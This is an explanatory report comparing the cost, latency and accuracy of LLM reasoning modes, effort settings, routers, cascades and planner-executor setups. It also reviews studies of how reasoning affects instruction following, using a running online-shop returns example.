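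*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models staff time in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate signs of cyberattacks. In its main scenario, about 208 of the 1,000 alerts received each day need an analyst. A correct answer from a language model cuts the time for a task by a quarter. The analyst notices a wrong answer only after spending that reduced time, and then does the whole task by hand. Compared with a correct answer, an error therefore adds the full cost of the original task, about $11 for a low-severity alert and $83 for a high-severity one.

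At the assumed wages, the analysts cost about $4,800 a day without AI, and each percentage point of accuracy saves 1% of that. The most accurate cloud model tested is right 92% of the time and would cost about $111 a day in tokens, compared with 87% and about $5 for a cheaper model. The five extra points of accuracy would save about $240 a day in wages for $106 more in tokens, so paying for accuracy makes sense here.

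A high price does not guarantee accuracy. Another of their cloud models has the same token prices as the best one but is right only 58% of the time. Under these assumptions, a model has to be right more than 75% of the time to save any labour, so the centre would be better off with no AI than with this model. Casoria and colleagues found almost no relationship between price and accuracy across the cloud models they surveyed (a rank correlation of 0.04, where 1 would mean that more expensive models were always more accurate). In the MATH experiment, R1 cost eight times as much per question as Qwen3 but made twice as many mistakes.

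The security model has no separate allowance for reasoning and assumes that every AI model writes the same number of tokens. Its accuracy figures come largely from multiple-choice tests. It also assumes that an analyst will catch almost all errors. If the centre let the AI work alone and the AI missed a real attack, the loss could be $10.22 million, the average cost of an American data breach. One such miss every seven years would wipe out the savings from full automation.

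### Where the argument is weaker

All of these calculations depend on how much reasoning improves accuracy. Mathematics is close to the best case, with a gap of around 20 percentage points in the MATH experiment. If reasoning does not reduce errors at all, the denominator in the break-even rule is zero, and no price of error is high enough to justify paying for reasoning. Even when mistakes are expensive, a company still has to check that reasoning reduces them.

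*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best choice depends on the task. It compared models by the expected cost of getting one correct answer. Small models were cheapest for basic quantitative problems, large models for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems.

The MATH experiment also differs from routine work because its non-reasoning models wrote out their steps. Llama 3.1 405B used an average of 978 tokens per question, while the shop's direct tool call takes 50. The experiment therefore compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning. It also used different models for the two, all released in 2024 or 2025, so it cannot show what happens when a company turns reasoning on or off in a single current model. Zellinger and Thomson also acknowledge that the models may have seen similar questions during training,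 since the questions came from the part of MATH meant for training.

The rule can give very different answers for routine work, as IBM's Granite 4.2 8B shows. At the listed prices, reasoning adds about $112 to the cost of a million water-bottle requests. If each mistake costs $3.33 and nobody is waiting, reasoning has to prevent only 34 mistakes per million requests to pay for itself. If it also makes a customer wait an extra 30 seconds per request, and that time is valued at $12 an hour, the waiting adds $100,000 per million requests. Reasoning then has to prevent about 30,000 mistakes, which means lowering the error rate by about three percentage points.

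A company would struggle to detect the smaller of those improvements. With error rates around 5%, it would need to check roughly 3,600 requests in each mode to measure the difference to within one percentage point, assuming errors in the two modes are independent. That sample would be far too small to detect an improvement of 34 in a million. Where waiting is free and mistakes are expensive, a company might reasonably turn reasoning on without proof that it helps, as long as it has ruled out that reasoning makes things worse.

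Mistakes can also be cheap to correct automatically. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that samples several answers for each small step of a long puzzle. The 2025 paper estimates what different models would cost to finish the puzzle with a 95% chance of success. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest of the proprietary models. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, so another sample could expose a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson warn that resampling doesn't always expose mistakes, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer when asked again.

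### Support for the strongest models in 2026

In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, Wharton professor Mollick (2026) tells beginners to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and select the advanced model. According to a repost by MarketNews, he considers the default models fine for chatting but not for real work. His reason is that free models "are all optimized for chat, rather than accuracy" (quoted in 4o4 AI's *a guide to which ai to use in the agentic era*). This is good advice for subscribers, who pay nothing extra for each reasoned answer, but a company that pays by the token for a million similar requests has more to gain from testing a cheaper option.

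Boris Cherny of Anthropic argues that a slower model can save time overall. In a January 2026 post quoted in Alpha Insights' *claude code workflow recommendations*, he said he used Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on for everything. Although it was bigger and slower than Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model, he found that it needed less steering and used tools better, so it was almost always faster in the end. If he is right, the "extra seconds" in the break-even rule can be negative for a whole job even when each response is slower. His evidence is his own experience of programming with his employer's product, and processing returns is a very different task.

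Anthropic's later advice is more selective. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, says a larger model can cost less per task on hard work, because a smaller one makes many attempts when a task is near the limit of its ability. But she recommends the smaller model for routine work, where she sees "no reason to pay for capability the task doesn't need". Her charts are illustrative and don't show measured results. According to claudefa.st's *Claude Code Model Selection*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most workloads, even though it sells the more capable Fable.

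In July 2026, Willison was dividing his programming work in a similar way. He used his main model, Claude Fable, for design, auditing and anything else that needed judgement, and had it pass code-writing to Sonnet and trivial edits to the still cheaper Haiku. He reported getting a lot done and using up his Fable allowance more slowly.

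## The case for deciding request by request: effort settings, routers and cascades

A third view is that a company should decide for each request how much reasoning to use. Willison's split between Fable, Sonnet and Haiku is a manual way of doing this. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* argues that most business work needs "the right intelligence for each job", and cites Uber, which used up its entire AI budget in four months, as a warning. The online shop looks like a good candidate for this approach because most of its customers want one simple return, while a few want something like the full τ-bench task, where the return and the exchange can't both go through.

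Deciding request by request is worthwhile only if the shop can tell these requests apart cheaply and reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of a million requests are complicated, and that reasoning cuts the error rate on those from 20% to 8% but makes no difference to the rest. At the water-bottle prices, reasoning on every request adds $4,500 and prevents 12,000 mistakes, worth about $40,000 at $3.33 each. Reasoning on only the complicated requests would prevent the same mistakes for $450. Selection can therefore save at most $4,050, and the shop loses all of that if it overlooks about one complicated request in ten.

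The shop can misjudge more requests if the calculation includes the value of customers' waiting time. At $12 an hour, skipping reasoning on the 900,000 simple requests saves about $17,550, so the shop could miss up to 46% of the complicated ones before reasoning on every request became the better choice. With mistakes this expensive, the main benefit of choosing request by request is saving time.

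### Effort settings

The simplest tool is the reasoning effort setting, which a developer sends with a request. A higher level makes the model reason more, though it doesn't set an exact number of tokens. GPT-5 had four levels, from "minimal" to "high", and GPT-5.5 had five, from "none" to "xhigh", according to maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of developer documentation, says that GPT-5.1 used "none" by default, while earlier models defaulted to "medium". A company that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without specifying a level therefore turned reasoning off, perhaps without noticing.

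OpenAI's strongest models have since dropped the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "low" as the lowest effort level for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and offers "none" only on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, also rejects "none", according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Several leading Chinese models still allow reasoning to be turned off. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, hosted by Together AI.

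| Models | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No, but the models can skip it on simple questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, Qwen3.8 Flash, MiniMax M3 | Yes |

The settings also differ in what they control. OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning and answer length, the latter called verbosity. Claude's effort setting covers reasoning, answer text and tool calls together, as maju-tech explains, so a company that lowers it to save reasoning tokens should check that the model still looks up everything it needs.

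GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface only when reasoning is off. Developers who want to combine reasoning with function calls have to use the newer Responses interface.

Developers can now change the effort setting within a conversation. The shop could use low effort while the model finds the order, then raise it before a refund. With GPT-6, the developer inserts the change as a separate item and leaves the earlier text as it was, so the provider can keep reusing its cached copy. NanoGPT, a reseller of model access, documents the same feature for Claude Fable 5.1. TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. At those prices, processing 2,000 tokens afresh costs about 1.5 cents more than reading them from the cache. That is the price of 380 reasoning tokens,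 so a developer who lost the cache to save 300 would pay more overall.

Higher effort doesn't always improve accuracy. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna answered 53.4% correctly at low effort and 53.0% at high effort, using an average of 331 and 924 output tokens respectively. OpenAI recommends starting GPT-6.1 Terra at "medium" and going higher only if the improvement justifies the time and tokens. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) similarly advises young companies to match the model to the workload. But a single setting applies the same effort to simple and complicated requests, so varying the effort requires software that reads each request first.

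### Letting the model decide how long to reason

Reasoning models already adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the question, to some extent. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro generated a median of 172 reasoning tokens on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 852 on the harder GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.8 Flash generated 435 and 6,089. Qwen's median on GPQA Diamond was about seven times DeepSeek's, although the two models' average accuracy over five benchmarks differed by less than two points. The point at which a model stops reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a question needs.

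Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a much cheaper model could end the reasoning sooner. They used Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe AI, which scores a fixed list of options in a single pass and writes no text. The procedure has three steps:

1. The reasoning model starts work on a multiple-choice question. If it finishes within 1,500 tokens, its answer stands.
2. If it doesn't, the software cuts it off and gives Jev the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning.
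3. Jev picks an option.

For comparison, they also made the interrupted reasoning model answer on the spot. The table shows averages for seven reasoning models on five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Estimated time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 76.9% | $4.44 | 72.6 s |
| Cut at 1,500 tokens, reasoning model answers | 71.7% | $1.46 | not listed |
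| Cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev answers | 75.8% | $1.29 | 16.5 s |

Giving up about one point of accuracy saves roughly 70% of the cost and more than three quarters of the time. However, Wang and colleagues calculated the times from stored reasoning and each model's writing speed, without interrupting a model in live use. A company would also have to check whether its provider stops charging when the company cancels a request.

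The average hides large differences between tasks. The method scored 6.3 points below full reasoning on GPQA Diamond but 1.3 points above it on MMLU-Pro. Jev also answered 68.0% of the questions correctly with no reasoning to read, so many of them needed little or no reasoning.

A more elaborate version had Jev check the reasoning every 500 tokens. The software could stop the reasoning when Jev's confidence was high and it chose the same option twice in a row, or when it rated the answer as settled and more reasoning as unlikely to help. This saved 71.3% of the cost of full reasoning and lost 0.58 points of accuracy. A fixed limit on reasoning, tuned separately for each model and benchmark, saved 63.3% and lost 0.13 points. Most of the benefit came from having a limit, which a developer can set without a second model.

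Using GPT-6 Luna alone at low effort was even simpler. It cost less than the combination with Jev in all 28 of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and was at least as accurate in 18 of them. A company should try a cheap model at low effort before building a system to interrupt an expensive one.

The method is also limited in the shop because it needs readable reasoning, which OpenAI hides, and a list of possible answers. Jev could pick which of a customer's four orders to return, but it couldn't write the message explaining why an exchange is impossible.

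### Routers

A router reads the request and chooses a model or setting before any of them answers. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes on the requests it is unsure of. Zellinger and Thomson express the difference in two formulas:

*router cost = cost of routing + cost of the chosen model*

*cascade cost = cost of every model tried, added together*

Latency works the same way. The cost of routing is treated as negligible because the router is typically a small model with fewer than a billion parameters. But its decision is based on the request alone, without an attempted answer.

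The best-known router was the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each message to a fast model or a reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". The router broke down on launch day, and chief executive Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Within a week users could again choose between fast answers and reasoning, with automatic routing as a third option. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic routing for users of the free plan and the low-priced Go plan, who then got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning manually.

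This router probably raised OpenAI's costs. Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Routing costs less than using reasoning for every request, but most free users had been getting direct answers before the launch.

The savings that vendors advertise also depend on what they are compared with. Nvidia says its open-source router, NeMo Switchyard, cuts costs by 74%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*. Ramp advertises an average saving of 40% for its router, and shows a session that cost $45.62 where a frontier model would have cost $297.85. Nvidia's figure and Ramp's example are both comparisons with a frontier model, so a company that already uses a mid-priced model for everything would save less. The cost figures also don't show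 how many extra mistakes the cheaper models made.

Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested routing on work much like the shop's. Each time the customer writes, their router sends the conversation so far to the same language model that serves the customer, running with little or no reasoning, and asks it to answer SIMPLE or COMPLEX. The retail prompt lists warning signs, such as several orders, a damaged item or a fallback ("if X is not possible, do Y"), and instructs the model to choose COMPLEX when unsure. After the first COMPLEX, the rest of the conversation follows a stricter procedure. The model may ask the customer to clear up contradictions, and before it changes the database, it checks the proposed call again at higher reasoning effort.

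The test used the 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, with three pairings of an agent model and a customer model. Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. They used transcripts of the ordinary procedure to pick out 61 tasks with conflicting demands. Subtracting their results from the totals gives the results for the 53 routine tasks.

| Agent / simulated customer | 61 conflicted tasks, without → with router | 53 routine tasks, without → with router |
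|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 2.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 / Gemini 2.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

The conflicted tasks improved every time, but with ChatGPT 5.5 as the agent, the routine tasks got so much worse that the overall pass rate fell from 84.2% to 78.1%. Chen and colleagues explain that routine requests can dilute the benefit of stricter control, but dilution can't turn a gain into a loss. They also report that the router never sent a routine task to the stricter procedure, so the drop came from either chance or some side effect of the added software. A company would want to know which before installing the software.

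Their results also suggest that difficulty is often hard to predict from the opening message. In the first pairing, each conflicted task was run four times, and the router escalated only 21 of the 61 tasks even once. Most of the conversations it did escalate had looked routine at first. The conflict became apparent when the model retrieved a record or found an item out of stock, or when the customer had second thoughts. A router that reads only the opening message would miss these cases. Reading every message costs more. At the water-bottle prices, each check of a 1,000-token conversation adds $0.0020, almost half the cost of the direct call. At the price Wang and colleagues paid for Jev, the same check would cost less than a hundredth of a cent, but it would be useful only if a decision model can spot a complicated return.

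A banking experiment suggests that routing is only one of several ways to save money. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), published by O'Reilly on 4 December, describes adapting the instructions to each model's typical failures. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Because the experiment included the adapted instructions, the result in the title can't be attributed to routing alone.

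Nambiar's costs leave out developer time. If a frontier model cost 10 cents per task, cutting the cost to 7% of that would save 9.3 cents per task, and it would take about 86,000 tasks to recover $8,000 of developer time. A bank with millions of requests would recover that quickly, but a small firm might never recover it. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a benchmark supplies but a company usually has to build.

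### Cascades

A cascade has more to go on than a router, because it can examine an actual answer. Zellinger and Thomson had the small model estimate the probability that its own answer was correct. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the question went to the large model. How well this works depends on whether the small model doubts the answers that are in fact wrong, as their formula for the error rate makes clear:

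*cascade error = (1 − p) × small model's error + p × large model's error + Cov(passed on, large model wrong) − Cov(passed on, small model wrong)*

Here *p* is the share of questions passed on, and each covariance measures how strongly passing on a question is associated with one of the models getting it wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 405B gets 30.6% of the hardest mathematics questions wrong, and Qwen3 235B gets 2.8% wrong. If a cascade tried Llama first and passed half the questions to Qwen3 at random, both covariances would be zero and the error rate would be 16.7%. If that half contained every question that either model gets wrong, the covariance would be 15.3 points for Llama and 1.4 points for Qwen3, and the error rate would be 16.7 − 15.3 + 1.4 = 2.8%. The cascade would then be as accurate as Qwen3 alone while using it for only half the questions.

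Zellinger and Thomson placed each of three non-reasoning models before Qwen3 in a cascade. They tuned the cascade's threshold on 250 hard questions and tested it on another 250. When waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally did better than the cascades if a mistake cost more than $0.10. That break-even cost rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 per minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 per minute. So cascades, too, are mostly worth using when waiting is expensive.

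The exception was the cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B. It beat Qwen3 alone in the vast majority of cases, even with mistakes priced at $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was a worse mathematician than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was much better at recognising its own wrong answers. A company that picks the first model of a cascade by its benchmark score could easily pick the wrong one. (Its second role as the marker may have flattered it, though Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be small.)

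Cascades also save less time than simple arithmetic suggests. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson again put Llama 3.1 405B in front of a reasoning model. It answered when it was confident, passed on questions it was less sure of, and sent those it had least confidence in straight to a human expert. If it handles a share *u* of the questions without the reasoning model, one would expect

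*average latency = Llama's latency + (1 − u) × reasoning model's latency*

With *u* at one half and the latencies from the previous section, DeepSeek R1 should take 12.4 + 0.5 × 89.7 = 57.3 seconds on average instead of 89.7, a saving of 36%. The measured saving was 26%. The same calculation for the other models, and for cost, gives the expected figures in this table:

| Reasoning model | Time saved, expected | Time saved, measured | Cost saved, expected | Cost saved, measured |
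|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 26% | 45% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 28% | 12% | 2% |
| o3 | 32% | 13% | 31% | 15% |

Zellinger and Thomson call the shortfall "latency drag". The questions that Llama passes on are harder than average, and reasoning models generate more tokens on hard questions. The 89.7-second average includes the easy questions, which no longer reach R1. Sending the very hardest questions to a person removes some slow cases, but not enough to make up for the difference. The extra tokens also reduce the cost savings, almost to nothing for Qwen3.

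Accuracy also fell by about 3%, averaged over different shares of questions sent to the expert. The experiment assumed that the expert answered instantly and without mistakes. In the shop, each question sent to an employee would take minutes and cost far more than any reasoning by the model.

Long reasoning can be a useful warning sign that an answer is wrong. When the longest 7.5% of Qwen3's responses went to a human expert, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to under 1%. R1 improved similarly, but o3 did not. A company knows the length only after it has paid for the reasoning, so this signal can help it decide when to call in a person, but not whether to use reasoning.

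Other signals come from the form of an answer. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), an article from a commercial benchmark, compares two models on a classification task. Qwen 3.7 Plus mostly failed by writing too little, which software can detect, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 mostly chose the wrong class, which may go unnoticed. Tool calls can fail in both ways. The shop's software rejects a refund call that lacks an order number and can then try a stronger model, but it accepts a call that names the wrong item from the right order. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, a cheap model, helped by examples from a stronger one, answers the same step several times, and the signal is whether its answers agree.

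### Planning with one model and executing with another

A company can also split a single job between models, with a reasoning model planning the steps and cheaper models carrying them out. OpenAI recommended a version of this for its older models, in which the planner also picks a GPT model for each step, depending on whether the step needs intelligence or speed. Argon AI, which makes software for the pharmaceutical industry, used o1 to break large questions into smaller ones for other models.

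Suppose the shop needs six calls to settle a complicated return. At the water-bottle figures, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model reasons on all six calls | $0.054 | 33 s |
| Large model reasons once, then makes five direct calls | $0.032 | 10.5 s |
| Large model reasons once, then small model makes five direct calls | $0.011 | 9.3 s |

The division saves money and time because only the first call includes reasoning. It works without predicting which requests are hard, but only if the plan still fits what the shop's records show. The conflicts that Chen and colleagues found usually emerged partway through a conversation, after a planner would have finished. A small model following an outdated plan might cancel an order that the customer now wants to keep, so the software needs a rule for going back to the planner.

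The order can also be reversed, as in OpenAI's example of a returns process. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini collect the order details, identify the problem and find the return policy. The reasoning model o3-mini then decides whether to allow the return. This is probably the safer design for the shop, because the reasoning happens after the records arrive and just before the refund.

Newer models can divide the work themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to split work among "subagents", additional models working in parallel, but warns that it may delegate less often than a developer wants and recommends stating in the prompt when it should. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a similar division between the latest pair, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. A company that wants most of its calls to go to the cheaper model still has to write that rule.

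## Does reasoning improve instruction following?

Early research found that many models in 2025 met fewer of a prompt's requirements when they reasoned before answering. In newer comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, reasoning improves instruction following more often than it worsens it, but models still follow some kinds of rules less well when they reason.

### The 2025 finding

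*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose requirements depend on one another. A ComplexBench prompt may ask for several steps in order, or for one of two tasks depending on a condition. A model that fails one requirement also fails every requirement that depends on it.

Each model answered the prompts directly, and again after being told to think step by step about the constraints. Most were non-reasoning models, prompted to reason rather than trained to do so.

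On IFEval, 12 of the 13 models in the results table did worse with reasoning, and the average score across all 13 fell by 5.6 percentage points. Llama 3 8B fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%. Only Mixtral 8x7B improved, from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with reasoning, including Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 10 points, and DeepSeek-V3, which lost 0.1.

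Scores fell much less for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench with its built-in thinking on, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 1.9 and 0.1 points below V3 on the same benchmarks. The large drops are mainly a reason not to add "think step by step" to the prompt of a non-reasoning model.

### How a model neglects a rule it has read

Suppose the online shop limits replies to 60 words, and a customer wants to return a bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. A reasoning model works out that the policy permits the return or the exchange but not both, compares the savings and lists what the customer needs to know. Its reply covers every point but runs to 90 words. A direct answer might have been less thorough but stayed within the limit.

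Li and colleagues found this pattern when they read the IFEval answers and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. When a prompt had several requirements, the reasoning models often planned the content well but missed a mechanical rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capitals. They also added seemingly helpful extras, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

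Reasoning helped in other cases. One prompt asked for a cover letter ending with a phone number and nothing after it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number and failed. With reasoning on, it treated even punctuation as breaking the rule.

The failures can be just as small. In another prompt, the same model had to copy the request word for word and then write a hotel advertisement without commas. With reasoning on, it copied one sentence too many, and that sentence contained a comma.

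Li and colleagues' explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They measured the average weight on the tokens that state the constraints:

*constraint attention = total weight on the constraint tokens ÷ number of constraint tokens*

In most cases, this average was lower while the model wrote its answer if the model had reasoned first. The average drop was larger where reasoning had made the answer worse.

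Some of the drop is arithmetic, because the weights always add up to 1. The average weight per token is 1/100 when a model starts its answer straight after a 100-token prompt, and 1/550 when it first writes 450 tokens of reasoning. The length of the reasoning alone doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the failures, since Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between that length and how well the model followed instructions. The layer-by-layer measurements come from two models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. More attention to the rules is also not always better. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that, on mathematics tasks, seven models paid more attention to the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones.

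### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the loss:

- They added three or four corrected examples to the prompt.
- They had the model check its reasoning and answer in a second pass, and revise the answer if necessary.
- They let the model decide from the instruction whether to reason.
- They trained a separate classifier to make that decision.

Averaging their IFEval results over the 13 models gives these scores:

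| Method | Average IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8% |
| Reasoning | 58.2% |
| Reasoning with corrected examples | 49.3% |
| Reasoning with a second check | 62.4% |
| Model decides whether to reason | 57.5% |
| Classifier decides whether to reason | 63.1% |

The classifier recovered 4.9 of the 5.6 points lost, but no remedy beat direct answers on average. Li and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each model, using half the prompts for training and half for testing. A company would need to train and test one on its own requests, and do so again whenever it changed models.

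The second check worked best for some of the stronger models. It raised DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3%, three points above its direct answers, and Qwen2.5 7B to 74.3%, almost 11 points above. But the check requires another pass, and Li and colleagues did not give the direct answers the same chance of correction. On ComplexBench, the check lowered most models' scores.

Letting the model decide whether to reason worked better on ComplexBench, where it raised every model's score. Llama 3.1 70B recovered from 60.2% to 66.7%, almost level with its direct answers. On IFEval, Mixtral's score fell from 56.4% to 33.1%, which lowered the average. Given the choice, models tended to reason even when they didn't need to.

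The corrected examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 8 points, to slightly above its score for direct answers, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's by nearly 33 points. Li and colleagues call the gains from this method modest, which overstates the average result.

### Mathematics with rules attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model to reason about mathematics makes it worse at following instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts. Each combines a maths problem, from primary-school to competition level, with one, two or three rules, such as answering in Chinese or using only lower case. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 models tested, following all the rules in 50.7% of prompts.

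They also trained models themselves. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Obeyed all rules | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Examples of long reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Training the model only for correct answers improved its mathematics but made it worse at following rules. Adding a small reward for tidy formatting recovered most of that loss, so the trade-off depends at least partly on what the training rewards.

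Fu and colleagues found that longer reasoning correlated with lower compliance, whereas Li and colleagues found no correlation. Problem difficulty could explain the correlation, since hard problems elicit longer reasoning and may also make rules harder to follow. But Fu and colleagues also forced one small model to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and its compliance fell steadily. They also found that repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning raised the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B followed all of them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%.

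### The same models with reasoning on and off

MathIF compared reasoning models with one another, so it doesn't show what a company gains or loses by turning reasoning on. Two later studies directly compared reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, with the same weights and prompts in both modes. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) presents results on 57 new prompts in the style of IFEval. The table shows selected results from both.

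| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | IFEval | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | IFEval | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.2 |
| Hunyuan-4B | IFEval | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.3 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | IFEval | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | FlagEval | 75.0% | 70.6% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FlagEval | 68.9% | 70.2% | +1.3 |
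| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FlagEval | 62.7% | 75.9% | +13.2 |
| GPT-5 (minimal and high effort) | FlagEval | 70.2% | 88.6% | +18.4 |

All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with reasoning, but none of the individual drops is clearly more than chance. When the same prompts run in both modes, only those that switch between pass and fail contribute to the difference, and its 95% margin is roughly

*margin = 1.96 × √(number of prompts that switch) ÷ number of prompts*

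Qwen3-1.7B's drop of 3.5 points is slightly smaller than its margin of 3.8 points, which is based on about 109 of the 541 prompts having switched. Hunyuan's gains are also within their margins.

FlagEval is a small test in which each prompt is worth 1.75 points, so Claude Sonnet 4's drop amounts to two or three prompts. The gains for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are too large to dismiss as a difference of a few prompts. GPT-5 gained 12.3 of its 18.4 points by moving from minimal to low effort, the cheapest increase.

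More recent evidence comes from IFBench, the harder successor to IFEval. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, assembled 11 pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, using mostly Artificial Analysis data from May 2026. They rated each pair with this formula:

*score = accuracy gain in percentage points ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)*

A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1. The average score on IFBench was above 1, among the highest of the seven benchmarks, though some model pairs scored below 1. The average excludes one pair because the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 output tokens, against 48,000 for the reasoning version, probably because of a malfunction.

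In the water-bottle example, reasoning multiplies output by ten, so a score of 1 would mean a gain of ten points. Reasoning adds $0.0045 to each request, so that gain would be worth the money if a mistake cost more than 4.5 cents and nobody was waiting for the response. Wani and colleagues advise against reasoning for formatting steps, which they group with tasks that benefit little from it, but their own IFBench result is a reason to test that advice before following it.

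The overall penalty has therefore largely disappeared in the newer comparisons. Better training is a plausible reason, since Pyatkin and colleagues showed that models can learn to obey checkable constraints through reinforcement learning. Proving this would require comparing two versions of a reasoning model that differ only in whether they were trained this way.

### Which rules suffer

Even when the overall score barely changes, reasoning changes which rules a model breaks. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail for the Qwen3 models, and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of instruction into three groups:

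| Kind of rule | Examples | Change for Qwen3, in points | Change for Hunyuan, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and structure | Number of words, how often a letter appears | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact form | No commas, all lower case, a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Other | Valid JSON, required keywords, forbidden words | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split for Qwen3 is partly a result of that choice. The Hunyuan models are the real test of the split, and all four showed the same pattern.

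The groups do not entirely match what Li and colleagues saw. They listed broken word limits among the typical failures, but compliance with word counts improved here. Compliance with fixed closing phrases got worse, even though reasoning had corrected the cover letter in their study. A company can't assume that reasoning will improve compliance with a particular rule just because it did with another model.

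Much of the drop in compliance with exact-form rules comes from longer answers, which leave more room for errors such as a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the drop for Qwen3 shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Ordinary software can also enforce many of these rules. For example, the shop could add a fixed closing phrase to every reply itself instead of relying on the model to include it.

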